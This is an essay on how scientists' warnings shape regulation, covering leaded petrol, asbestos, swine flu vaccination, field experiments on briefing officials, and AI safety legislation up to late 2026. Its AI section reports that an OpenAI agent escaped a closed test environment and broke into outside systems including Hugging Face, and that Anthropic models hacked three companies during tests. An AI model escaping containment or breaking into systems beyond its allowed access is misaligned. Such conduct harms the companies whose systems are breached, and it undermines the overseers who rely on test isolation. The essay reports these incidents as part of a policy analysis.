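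Health was only one reason for the change. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers began fitting in the mid-1970s to meet limits on other pollutants, so the industry that had introduced leaded petrol now needed unleaded. *Ethyl lead gas history* dates the end of the American market to 1986, although a complete ban for road vehicles came only in 1996. In Europe, a 1998 protocol began a phase-out that lasted until 2005, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Algeria, the last country selling leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. The 2022 review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths to leaded petrol.

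The 1925 conference on leaded petrol probably helped to delay regulation. Cities and states had already banned the fuel, and a favourable finding from eminent scientists made the bans harder to defend. New York City's ban lasted a little over three years. But production might not have stopped without the conference, and the car and oil industries would have opposed the local bans anyway. The government's decision to leave later research to Ethyl did more damage than the conference.

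### Asbestos and the lie detector

The European Environment Agency collected 14 histories of hazards in a 2001 report, *Late lessons from early warnings*, and published a second volume in 2013. Asbestos had one of the longest delays between warning and regulation. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain first required factories to control the dust in 1931, and the European Union adopted a general ban in 1999, to take effect by 2005. Deane already had access to regulators because she worked for the government, but the cancers that asbestos causes usually take decades to appear. By the time doctors had established the link, builders had put asbestos into millions of buildings.

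The polygraph, or lie detector, met much more resistance in courts than in workplaces. After a murder trial in 1922, an American federal court refused to admit scientific evidence unless scientists generally accepted the method behind it, and the polygraph failed this test. Employers could buy the machine without having to prove that it worked. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found only limited evidence that polygraph tests were valid. It also estimated that Americans outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year for hiring purposes, as Aidinoff and Kaiser report in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using the polygraph to screen applicants, so Aidinoff and Kaiser go too far when they say the device escaped democratic oversight.

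### How often are warnings false alarms?

While preparing the 2001 volume, the Agency's editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) reported a systematic search for such examples. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, many from a few books critical of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not real.

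| Class | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence supports the warning | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | Evidence remains uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
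| Risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | Regulators acted on a risk that was not real | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned irradiated food, a 1976 swine flu vaccination programme and a disease of American maize. In the maize case, officials had farmers plant more in 1971 because they expected heavy losses that never came. Regulators restricted a harmless product only in the saccharin and food irradiation cases.

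Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced, but their numbers do not fully support this. If all 32 unresolved risks turned out not to be real, and regulators had acted on each one, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. The 88 cases are also a collection of complaints, so they can't show what share of all warnings are false.

Other critics have focused on the criteria. Responding to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For instance, they treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. He thought such criteria could explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but still think there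 are few genuine false alarms.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, objected in an article on Cambridge Network that the study could count a scare as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it. The objection is a good one, although the article wrongly says that the study left the safety of the MMR vaccine unresolved. The study does not count the MMR scare as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. But fewer British parents had their children vaccinated because of the scare, which shows that a mistaken warning can do harm even when no rule changes.

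### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

The swine flu programme is the best documented of the four false alarms, though it concerned a virus rather than a technology. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists were also alarmed because no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and some thought such epidemics came every eleven years, which made 1977 the next likely date.

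At a March meeting of the government's vaccine advisers, one member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The minutes record no real discussion of the idea. Several advisers reportedly rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, because in 1957 the flu had spread widely when only about a quarter of the vaccine had been used. On 24 March President Gerald Ford met leading experts, who unanimously backed vaccinating the whole country, and he asked Congress for $135 million.

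A British team then gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the team concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary. The programme went ahead. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths. This rare nerve disease was more common among vaccinated people. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million vaccinations. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The vaccinations cost federal, state and local governments more than $124 million, and the government paid another $83 million to people who sued.

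Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction given what scientists knew, and a rough calculation supports them. The 1968 epidemic cost the United States $3.9 billion. If a vaccine could prevent a loss of that size, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the probability of a similar epidemic was above about 3.5 per cent. This supports buying the vaccine more clearly than giving it to people before anyone had seen a second outbreak.

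The experts also met nearly all of Haas's conditions for influence. Officials were uncertain, the experts agreed with one another, and some of them ran the agency in charge. They persuaded a president within about two months, with a forecast that proved wrong.

### Is earlier better?

An early inquiry is likely to find little when a harm develops slowly. In May 1925 Hayhurst argued that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. The committee then studied drivers over a similar period, and Kehoe cited the committee's findings as a reason not to spend public money on further research. Scientists who press for an early decision may get one that lasts much longer than the evidence justifies.

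Hansen and Tickner recommend planning from the start to review decisions as knowledge improves. The ozone treaty's members did this with their expert panels, whereas the review of leaded petrol depended on a company that wanted to sell it. Storing the swine flu vaccine would also have allowed a review, though at some risk of acting too late. Scientists can be an obstacle too, and the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises those who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

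Waiting would not have helped the scientists who warned about lead. When Clark wrote to the Public Health Service in October 1922, nobody was selling leaded gasoline yet, and the experiments might have taken a year. The experiments might have missed the slow effects of lead, but they would have given Hamilton and Henderson some government data that Ethyl could not veto.

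## What do experiments show about researchers' influence on officials?

Histories of leaded petrol or ozone cannot show for certain what officials would have done without the scientists' advice. Researchers can estimate this with a randomised trial, in which they give advice to randomly chosen officials and compare them with the rest. A few teams have run such trials with mayors and legislators. Others have measured how governments use research across many cities or thousands of documents.

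A comparison group matters because officials change their minds for many reasons. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a survey of local policymakers, found that Republican support for regulating AI rose from 43 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023. A researcher who briefed a few Republican officials during that period could have wrongly attributed their growing support to the briefings.

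### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

The best experimental evidence that research can change what a government does comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment. The other 937 received no invitation.

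Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received invitations telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders, and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of them. In the control group, 31.7 per cent said yes. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points, so the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

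Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended. They were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, so comparing them directly with the control group would have been unfair. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for the low attendance.

Tax officials in the invited municipalities also estimated more accurately how well the letters worked. They had not attended the session, so the mayors had probably passed the information on to them. Hjort and colleagues concede that the session may have worked simply by drawing attention to the letters, and that a recommendation alone might have worked as well.

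A separate experiment with 764 local officials tested whether research changes their beliefs. Officials estimated the effect of a programme for young children, saw the result of a real study, and estimated again. On average, their estimates moved substantially towards the study's result, though about a quarter of officials did not change theirs. Officials gave more weight to larger studies.

### How many briefings for one extra adoption?

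About ten mayors must attend a session for one extra municipality to adopt the reminder letters (1 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 9.7). If those ten resembled the control group, about three would have sent the letters anyway, one would start because of the session, and six still would not send them.

At 37.9 per cent attendance, organisers would need to invite about 26 mayors for ten to attend. The effect of attendance is very uncertain, and the plausible range runs from one adoption for every five mayors who attend to none, however many attend.

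### Matching congressional offices with researchers

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, tested a more personal kind of engagement in the US Congress. They asked congressional offices what they were already working on, then introduced their staff to researchers who studied those subjects. Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024) gives the opioid crisis as one example. The researchers could write fact sheets, give briefings or comment on draft bills, but could not lobby.

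The trial covered child and family policy. In 2019 the team randomly assigned 96 offices to the programme or to a control group that received only publicly available research material. It also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to ordinary training. Over the next six months the offices introduced 405 bills about children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" programme offices than control offices introduced a bill with such language. Social Science Space reports this as 23 per cent more bills, but the figure refers to offices.

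The article's text gives no margin of error for this figure and does not make clear whether it is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. About 65 per cent of all the offices introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were equal in size, a ratio would mean roughly 72 per cent against 58, a gap that could easily arise by chance with fewer than 50 offices in each group. A difference in percentage points would mean about 77 per cent against 54, which is harder to attribute to chance.

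A bill also counted if it only called for a study, and most bills introduced in Congress never become law. The trial therefore shows, at most, that researchers can get evidence into the text of proposals. The programme's designers also ran the trial themselves.

In a survey, staff in the programme valued research as a way to understand issues 7 per cent more than the control group did. They did not value it more for deciding policy directly or for defending a position they already held. Haas expects experts to influence officials mainly by changing how officials see a problem. The survey result is similar to what his theory would predict, although a 7 per cent difference on a questionnaire is a small effect.

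The programme also helped researchers keep up their contact with policymakers, which declined in the control group as the trial went on.

### Cities that had run their own trials

Officials who have tested a policy themselves should not need an outside expert to persuade them. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied 30 American cities that had run 73 trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a small change to a letter, email or other message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff had helped design the messages, and city lawyers had cleared them. The researchers then spent a year asking the departments what they had done with the results.

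The cities adopted a tested message after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent. The trials randomised residents, not cities, so the comparisons below show what correlated with adoption but cannot prove what caused it.

| What differed between the trials | Adoption at the lower end | Adoption at the higher end |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | 17% (bottom third) | 38% (top third) |
| Strength of the evidence | 25% (no clear benefit) | 30% (statistically significant benefit) |
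| City population | 22% (smaller) | 32% (larger) |
| City employee who worked on the trial | 19% (had left) | 33% (still there) |
| The message itself | 12% (new) | 67% (already in use before the trial) |

Only the last difference, between new and existing messages, is too large to be plausibly due to chance. It was still 52 points, with a standard error of 13, after DellaVigna and colleagues adjusted for the strength of the evidence and the features of the city. They had asked 118 people, mostly researchers, to forecast the results. On average, the forecasters expected a gap of only 11 points, and they expected the size of the effect to matter more than it did.

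DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for sending it, so it only has to change the wording. For a new letter, somebody has to set up that routine, and the cities that failed to adopt one usually sent nothing. Cost does not explain the gap, which was similar for online messages that cost almost nothing to send. City employees said it would help them most if their leaders made the work a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

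By this estimate, the cities gained only a third of the improvement available to them. When the same authors reanalysed the Brazilian data, they found that the session was more persuasive in municipalities that already had some kind of reminder, though they warn that another model also fits the data.

### Which party is in charge

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, counted the scientific papers cited in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from think tanks with a political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

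Committees deal with different subjects, so the researchers also followed the same committees as control passed from one party to the other. After a switch from Republicans to Democrats, a committee's documents contained on average 196 more scientific citations over the next two-year Congress. The researchers found no similar increase in the Congresses before a switch, which makes it more likely that the change of party caused the increase.

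The two parties also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, compared with the 12 to 13 per cent expected if party made no difference. In one pair of think-tank reports on the minimum wage, only one of the 62 cited papers appeared in both. The left-leaning authors cited research on who gains from a minimum wage, while the right-leaning authors cited research on lost jobs.

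Citations are weak evidence of influence, because an author may cite a paper that only supports what she had already decided. Many of the committee documents are hearing records, including witnesses' own statements, and committee leaders largely choose the witnesses. Part of the gap between the parties may therefore reflect whom each invited, which is the kind of filtering Waldman describes.

A later study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), looked at the papers that both sides cite. These tended to be older and more prominent than the rest, and were common in health costs and public finance but scarce in environmental governance. In computer science, the share of papers cited by both sides was only about a quarter or a fifth of what chance would produce. The results are correlations, but they suggest a difficulty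 for early warnings, which rely on new research that other scientists have not yet had time to confirm.

### An experiment on AI policy

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment in which the researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. They randomly assigned each office to receive expert information, a story about AI's effects on people, or background on the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the background email. These are relative increases, so they could represent few extra offices if few responded to the background email.

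*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff's summary of the trial, concludes that stories persuaded legislators as effectively as expertise did. The result is disappointing for scientists who think their knowledge gives them a special claim on officials' attention, and it concerns only attention, the lowest level of influence. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more with both kinds of message. This agrees with Haas's expectation that experts matter most where a state is new to a subject, though the researchers could not randomly assign experience.

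### Where the experiments and the histories agree

Access to officials helped in the trials, as it had helped Szilard when Einstein signed his letter. The Brazilian mayors attended a session at their own association's convention, and trained staff arranged the meetings in Washington. Neither team tested what happens when an unknown scientist writes to an official uninvited, so their results may overstate what such a scientist could achieve.

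Timing probably helped too. The mayors were about to start a four-year term, and the congressional offices had chosen the subject themselves. But neither team compared early briefings with late ones, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from timing. The histories remain the better evidence on the value of acting early.

Of the experiments, the city study most resembles the historical cases. The cities changed the wording of letters they were already sending. Similarly, the American ban on funding mirror life was a footnote to a policy that officials were already rewriting, and NIH attached its recombinant DNA guidelines to grants it was already making. In both historical cases, officials fitted scientists' advice into existing routines. Where governments had to build something new, as with international control of the atomic bomb, good advice was rarely enough.

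### What nobody has tested

The rate in Brazil, one adoption for every ten briefings, is a poor guide to what scientists can expect when they warn of an uncertain danger. The mayors were advised to send tax reminders, which bring in more money and do little harm to anyone. The advice was cheap to follow, several trials supported it, and no company paid experts to dispute it. The scientists who opposed leaded petrol in 1925 had none of these advantages, and they were asking the government to ban a profitable product.

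Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, which presents his experiment as part of an optimistic account of lawmakers, he recalls briefing about 75 of them in meetings on 16 real bills. These subjects were already on the legislators' agenda, whereas scientists giving an early warning usually have to persuade officials to take up the subject at all.

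Rare successes are the hardest to study with experiments. The American decision to build the atomic bomb depended heavily on Vannevar Bush, and we would learn little about an official like him from an average across many officials. Suppose that briefing a congressional office raises the chance that it secures a major new safety law from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. That could be well worth the researchers' time, but a trial would need about 2,300 offices in each group to detect the increase reliably, and Congress has only 535 voting members.

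## What have AI researchers' warnings to governments produced so far?

AI researchers have been pressing for major laws, which pass so rarely that a trial of briefings could hardly detect an effect on them. By early December 2026, the European Union and three American states had adopted binding rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most of these rules require companies to write safety plans, publish information and report accidents. Congress had passed nothing comparable, although its members had proposed bills that would let officials block a dangerous model. The strictest bills appeared within five months of incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into other companies' computers, so the researchers' warnings are not the only possible cause.

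### From principles to testing institutes

In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975, and endorsed 23 principles. One was that developers should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution that had no legal force. NIH had enforced the biologists' rules through its grants, but no public body could do the same for the AI principles because companies paid for much of the research.

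Governments paid more attention after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2017 meeting, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no company paused. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

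Eight days after the May statement, the British government announced a summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test models. The statement more plausibly steered the summit towards extreme risks than caused the government to hold it. The prime minister had met the heads of the same three companies the week before the statement, and his government had announced a team to study frontier models in April.

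The two institutes have fared differently. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more influence inside government, though neither can give companies orders. The US government's strongest action against AI models came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders, and CAISI's tests of the models had little effect on it.

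### Rules that bind

Europe is where researchers have most clearly influenced a regulatory text. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but lawmakers left the details to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners could comment on three drafts before the final version came out in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show in another way that they meet the Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta did not, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Scientists wrote most of the technical content, as they did for NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, but in the EU lawmakers had already decided that there would be rules.

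The drafting history of California's law allows a closer test. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess risks, adopt safeguards and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, and several large companies opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

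Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to recommend something better. They published their final report in June 2025. Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers, and in July he added duties for developers based on the report's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

| Proposal | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Experts' report | SB 53 (enacted) |
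|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Recommended openness about safety practices | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Recommended | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Recommended | Yes |
| Assessment by outsiders | Annual audits | Encouraged | Not compulsory |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | Not proposed | No |

Three of the experts' recommendations entered the law, whose opening findings refer to their report. But all three had already been in SB 1047, so the experts did not originate them. Haas noted that leaders sometimes consult experts to legitimate a choice, and the report seems to have shown Newsom which parts of a bill he had rejected were respectable enough to sign. Wiener's July version still required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them before the final vote. The researchers therefore influenced the text, but they had the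 most influence on the duties that burdened companies least.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar bill, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three state laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The governors of California and New York signed their laws months before the 2026 break-ins, so those two laws were not a response to them.

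Two international panels give governments non-binding advice on AI. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, which, like the IPCC's reports, assesses evidence without recommending policies. The same month, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 people to a new scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against. These panels give researchers a recognised place in the talks, but it is too early to expect their wording to appear in legislation.

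### July to December 2026

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment that month and got into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that it had wrongly believed were cut off from the internet.

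Bills followed within days. On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner proposed testing frontier models before deployment. On 23 July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies keep a way to shut their systems down. The same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits.

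On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban "superintelligence" permanently. Their definition, reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that could dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the government.

Five days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote publicly that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several of his former colleagues agreed under their own names. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, but that the Republican leadership gave no sign of hurrying. A senior committee Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's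 wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined consumer and AI safety groups in urging the Senate to set mandatory standards, citing the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Hinton briefed Congress that autumn, after members had introduced the main House bills.

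The White House chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with Trump that relied on internal controls and outside auditors. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that the government then formed a task force to work with the industry. The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

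On 3 December the task force met the companies and announced a timetable. News reports described 31 December as its deadline for the companies to hire outside auditors. But according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "agreed" to hire an auditor by then, to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for a board review by the same date. No law requires them to meet these dates.

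Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse unless somebody reintroduces it.

### The bills now before Congress

Two stricter proposals came after the election. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs's office described as bipartisan (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release (carried by Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two proposals with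 Trahan's revised version of FRONTIER.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main power | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor | Commerce could block a release, and CAISI could limit the pace of development | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR | Introduced in the Senate | No release without approval | Independent organisations |
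| FRONTIER | Introduced in July, since revised without Obernolte's support | Government could block a dangerous model, but would set no safety standards | Independent organisations |
| Sanders–Casar | Proposed | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Not applicable |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the first three. They say its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it as soon as the new session began, companies would not have to comply with most of it until the summer of 2028. The Commerce Secretary, however, would almost immediately gain the power to order an emergency halt.

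No bill is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final version, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favour.

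### Which ideas came from researchers?

The sponsors of one smaller bill have attributed it to a researchers' warning. George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act about a month after the Hugging Face breach. Whitesides's office said in a release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that the bill "responds directly" to "Pacing the Frontier". The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves, and let federal evaluators ask companies for figures on this. The signatories had asked for the means to control the pace of AI development, but the bill would only help to measure it. The release also cites the breach, so the warning was not the only influence.

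SAFE AI comes closer to what the employees wanted. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let CAISI make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and another on keeping humans in charge of AI research. They call it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. A break-in at a software company would more obviously lead to proposals for better security, shutdown switches and incident reports than to a limit on the pace of research, which the employees and then Amodei had been discussing. The clause on capability growth is therefore the best evidence that researchers' warnings have affected the content of a federal proposal, though the proposal is still a draft.

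Schiff's interest in independent monitors has a similar history. In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The next day, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator called such monitors one of the most promising suggestions and said legislation should require them. He also wrote that companies and researchers had been telling him about existential threats for years. SAFE AI would have the government's own evaluators do this monitoring, which would give companies less control over who inspects them.

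The FRONTIER Act is the best-documented case. Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft on 4 June and asked experts and the public for comments. By 23 July they had split off the safety provisions as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the change, points out that the new text overrode state law in only three areas, whereas the draft had overridden state rules on AI development generally. The new text also divided developers into three tiers instead of two. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in the release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

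Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that wants compulsory audits, had criticised the June draft. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, she praised the sponsors for improving it after "substantial engagement and feedback". She and Peters had reasons to say the consultation worked. Still, the text changed in the direction the critics had asked for, and most of those changes can't have been a response to OpenAI's admission two days before. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that the June version already provided for independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would assess developers.

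The revision continued after the election, when Trahan proposed in November to leave stricter state laws in force and to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's admission that its models had hacked three companies, the September warnings and her party's victory all came between the two versions, and nobody outside her office can say which mattered most. The drawback of the change is clearer, since Obernolte has not joined the new bill.

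### Break-ins, voters, lobbyists and China

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risks, thinks the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation did most to build support in Congress. The resignation was a warning from a researcher, and it drew attention because he gave up his shares in the company to make it. Coxon offered both a story and expertise, and state legislators in the 2021 trial had responded to the two about equally.

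The incidents explain the timing of many bills better than their content. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory government testing in 2025. Their bill would have covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This threshold comes from a 2023 executive order, and FRONTIER uses it too. The ideas were therefore available before anyone broke into Hugging Face, much as a list of dangerous influenza experiments existed long before the American funding ban. The change in July was that more members wanted to put their names to a bill.

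As written, the Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems they offer to others. The OpenAI agent had escaped during a test, with the help of a model that OpenAI had not released.

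Eleven bills carrying other parts of the June draft cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Public opinion had turned against fast development. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and Wiblin cites a figure of four in five who want safety rules even if they slow development. The election result is harder to interpret. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question did not separate fear of superintelligence from annoyance about electricity bills and local building. Voters in the same election also passed more than 40 measures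 to restrict data centres.

Other surveys ranked different issues higher. News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio* reports a survey in which voters' main concerns were the economy, health care and the war with Iran. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* lists prices, the war and corruption. The election will probably matter a great deal for AI bills, because it changed who decides which bills get a vote. But Democrats would probably have won without any warnings about AI.

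Public resistance to leaving AI unregulated also predates the incidents. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That vote left California, New York and Illinois free to legislate.

Politicians use rivalry with China to argue against limits on American companies. Erin Houchin, who sponsored both the June draft and FRONTIER, said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China". But the rivalry also creates support for export controls. In November lawmakers were trying to add restrictions on selling advanced chips to China to the annual defence bill, and House leaders from both parties said they supported this. A scandal over dealings between Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, and a customer suspected of supplying China strengthened the push. These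 restrictions were the AI measure closest to passing at the end of 2026, and they owed more to competition with China than to researchers' fears about losing control of AI.

### Do the companies' warnings serve the companies?

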